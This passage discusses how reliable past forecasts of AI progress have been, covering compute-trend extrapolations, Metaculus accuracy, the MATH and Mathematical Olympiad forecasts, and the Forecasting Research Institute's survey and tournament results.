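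Recent errors came more from the choice of trend than from any general bias. Projections from the most recent growth rate have lately been more accurate than those from the long-run average, but in 2018 the same method gave projections of training compute that were wrong by orders of magnitude. This record supports using the recent, faster rate to project a few months ahead much more than two years ahead.

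### Few long forecasts have come due

The election is 704 days away, and most of the forecasts with known outcomes looked ahead a year or less. Prieto found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts of about two years were less accurate than those of under a year, but both groups did only slightly better than chance. About 30% of the forecasts were worse than spreading the probability evenly over every allowed answer.

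Only a handful of numerical forecasts of AI capabilities made three or more years ahead have known outcomes. The clearest are the 2021 forecast for MATH and the 2022 forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad. Both concern mathematics, and both predicted slower progress than occurred. Projecting OpenAI's compute trend forward produced a large error in the opposite direction, but compute is an input rather than a capability. These cases are too few and overlap too much to give a reliable margin of error.

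Accuracy over one year doesn't show who will be right over longer periods. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later predicted benchmark results about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions from its 2022 tournament and beliefs about the risks of this century. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation of the capability index can be checked in October 2028, a month before the election.
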